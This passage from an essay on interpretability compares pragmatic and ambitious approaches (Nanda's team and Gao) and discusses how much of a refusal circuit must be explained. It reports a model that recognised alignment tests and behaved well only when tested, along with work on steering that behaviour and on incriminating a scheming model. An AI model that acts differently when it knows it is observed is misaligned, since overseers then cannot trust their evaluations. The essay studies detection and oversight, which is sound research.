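The third condition seems to require knowledge that researchers don't have. They want to ignore the remainder because they don't understand it, but they may have to understand it to know that they can ignore it. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao, makes a similar objection, arguing that a perfect answer to a question about an AI system requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the system invalidates it, which means taking in all of the system's detail. The commenter had once hoped that less exact arguments would be enough, but thinks that self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely make those arguments hard in practice too.

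For many purposes, researchers need to know only what a remainder does to the output, not how it does it. They can compare the refusal circuit with the full model on randomly chosen requests to learn how large ρ usually is and to put an upper bound on how often it causes failures. If n independent random requests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so 30,000 clean results support an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000. This is good evidence for an account of typical refusals, and a similar test on the edited model can support an edit.

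But sampling can't show that a failure is impossible, and its result holds only for requests like those in the sample. Someone trying to extract dangerous information doesn't choose requests at random, so the objection is largely right when the goal is assurance. The exceptions are proofs that cover every permitted input, such as those by Gross and colleagues and Hadad and colleagues, but so far they have been limited to small networks or narrow sets of inputs.

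Rice's doubt about separating relevant from irrelevant parts also applies to treating the remainder as one measurable thing. In the refusal model, ρ was 0.5 before the developer changed the circuit and 3.0 afterwards. The omitted parts don't make a fixed contribution, because what they do depends on what the circuit does. A measurement of the remainder is valid only for the conditions in which it was made, so researchers have to measure it again when they intervene in a new way.

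A limited de-idealization, of the kind Luo and Chua defend, might restore only the omitted parts most likely to matter for the purpose. A researcher worried about hidden requests could restore the components that respond to tables and see whether the circuit's outputs change. This only works if someone has thought of tables. As a safeguard, the researcher can first examine the inputs on which the circuit's and the model's outputs differ most, since these can reveal influences nobody suspected.

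### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to explain, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. The disagreement became explicit in December 2025, when Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They would instead choose problems relevant to the safety of advanced AI and judge their methods by whether they help solve those problems.

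The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with recognising a test by taking the difference in the model's activations between two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The post concludes that "partial understanding sufficed", since the researchers knew little about what else was happening in the model.

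In this example of editing, the researchers could try the change on the real model and see that it had an effect, so the unexplained part of the model mattered little for that purpose. It matters much more for interpreting the 8 percent. To conclude that the original tests had hidden misbehaviour, the researchers also had to rule out that the change itself had caused some of it. The post calls this kind of verification a core difficulty.

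Nanda's team also doubts that a measure of error can show whether an explanation is useful. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that lowered the reconstruction error, but they could not say what a lower but nonzero error allowed anyone to do. The same question arises for a circuit whose score improves from 0.85 to 0.90. The team learned more from tests on actual tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, and the classifiers mostly did not, although the features did help researchers discover things they were not looking for.

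The team thinks that networks contain some understandable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effect. This attitude fits Potochnik's view, since it treats some real causes as incidental to the patterns of interest.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team says that interpretability is good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so they choose goals that don't require highly certain explanations. If a model damages a security system, they want to find out whether it was scheming or merely confused. They call this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". A well-tested pathway from a hidden goal to the damage is strong evidence of scheming, even if much of the model remains unexplained. Failing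 to find such a pathway does little to rule out scheming, because the unexplained parts of the model could contain one.

Nanda's earlier post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, presents interpretability as one valuable safeguard among several, and he has not claimed that partial explanations can provide assurance. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, but expects a method that catches 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time to help when combined with other techniques. A monitor with those gaps can still be valuable because other safeguards may catch what it misses, but it can't support a guarantee by itself.

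Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, gives two main reasons to pursue the ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. Researchers may need to distinguish hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, for example to tell whether a model is scheming. They also want knowledge that will still apply to future systems, which may be very different. If nobody understands why an alignment method works, researchers can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares relying on such a method to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem disappears.

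For these purposes, the missing 10 percent of the refusal circuit is a serious problem even if every current edit succeeds. The hidden-request pathway could become more important in the next version of the model, and researchers who had ignored it would have no reason to expect this.

Gao therefore wants stricter tests than most circuit studies use. He looks for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures researchers can devise. He sees this as a reason to continue, because it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. Stricter tests also create an incentive problem, since a researcher who adopts one may do much more work for a result that looks no more impressive. As evidence of progress, he contrasts Wang and colleagues' circuit, which has over two dozen whole attention heads, with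 circuits in sparse networks that explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the sparse networks are new models built to be interpretable, and that full understanding might be impossible.

Nanda's team and Gao disagree about feasibility and how to measure progress, as well as about purpose. Nanda's team expects near-complete reverse-engineering to remain out of reach, while Gao thinks it is worth a large bet, and only further research can show who is right. Nanda's team would judge ambitious work by how much it helps with practical tasks, whereas Gao would judge it by increasingly strict tests of the explanation itself. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the pragmatic approach blurs two goals, and that researchers should commit either to understanding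 the machine or to improving a metric. The objection has some merit, because an edit can succeed for reasons its designers misunderstand. But Nanda's team also counts predicting an experiment's result as a practical task, and such predictions do test understanding.

Nanda's team and Gao can each accept the other's standard for the purpose it serves. Nanda's team doesn't say that a steering vector explains how a model recognises tests, and Gao doesn't deny that the vector can be useful. They disagree about what to do with a circuit that already explains typical cases well. Nanda's team would move on to the next safety problem unless the omitted parts were hindering a task. Gao would keep working on those parts, because he expects future problems to come from what researchers don't yet understand.
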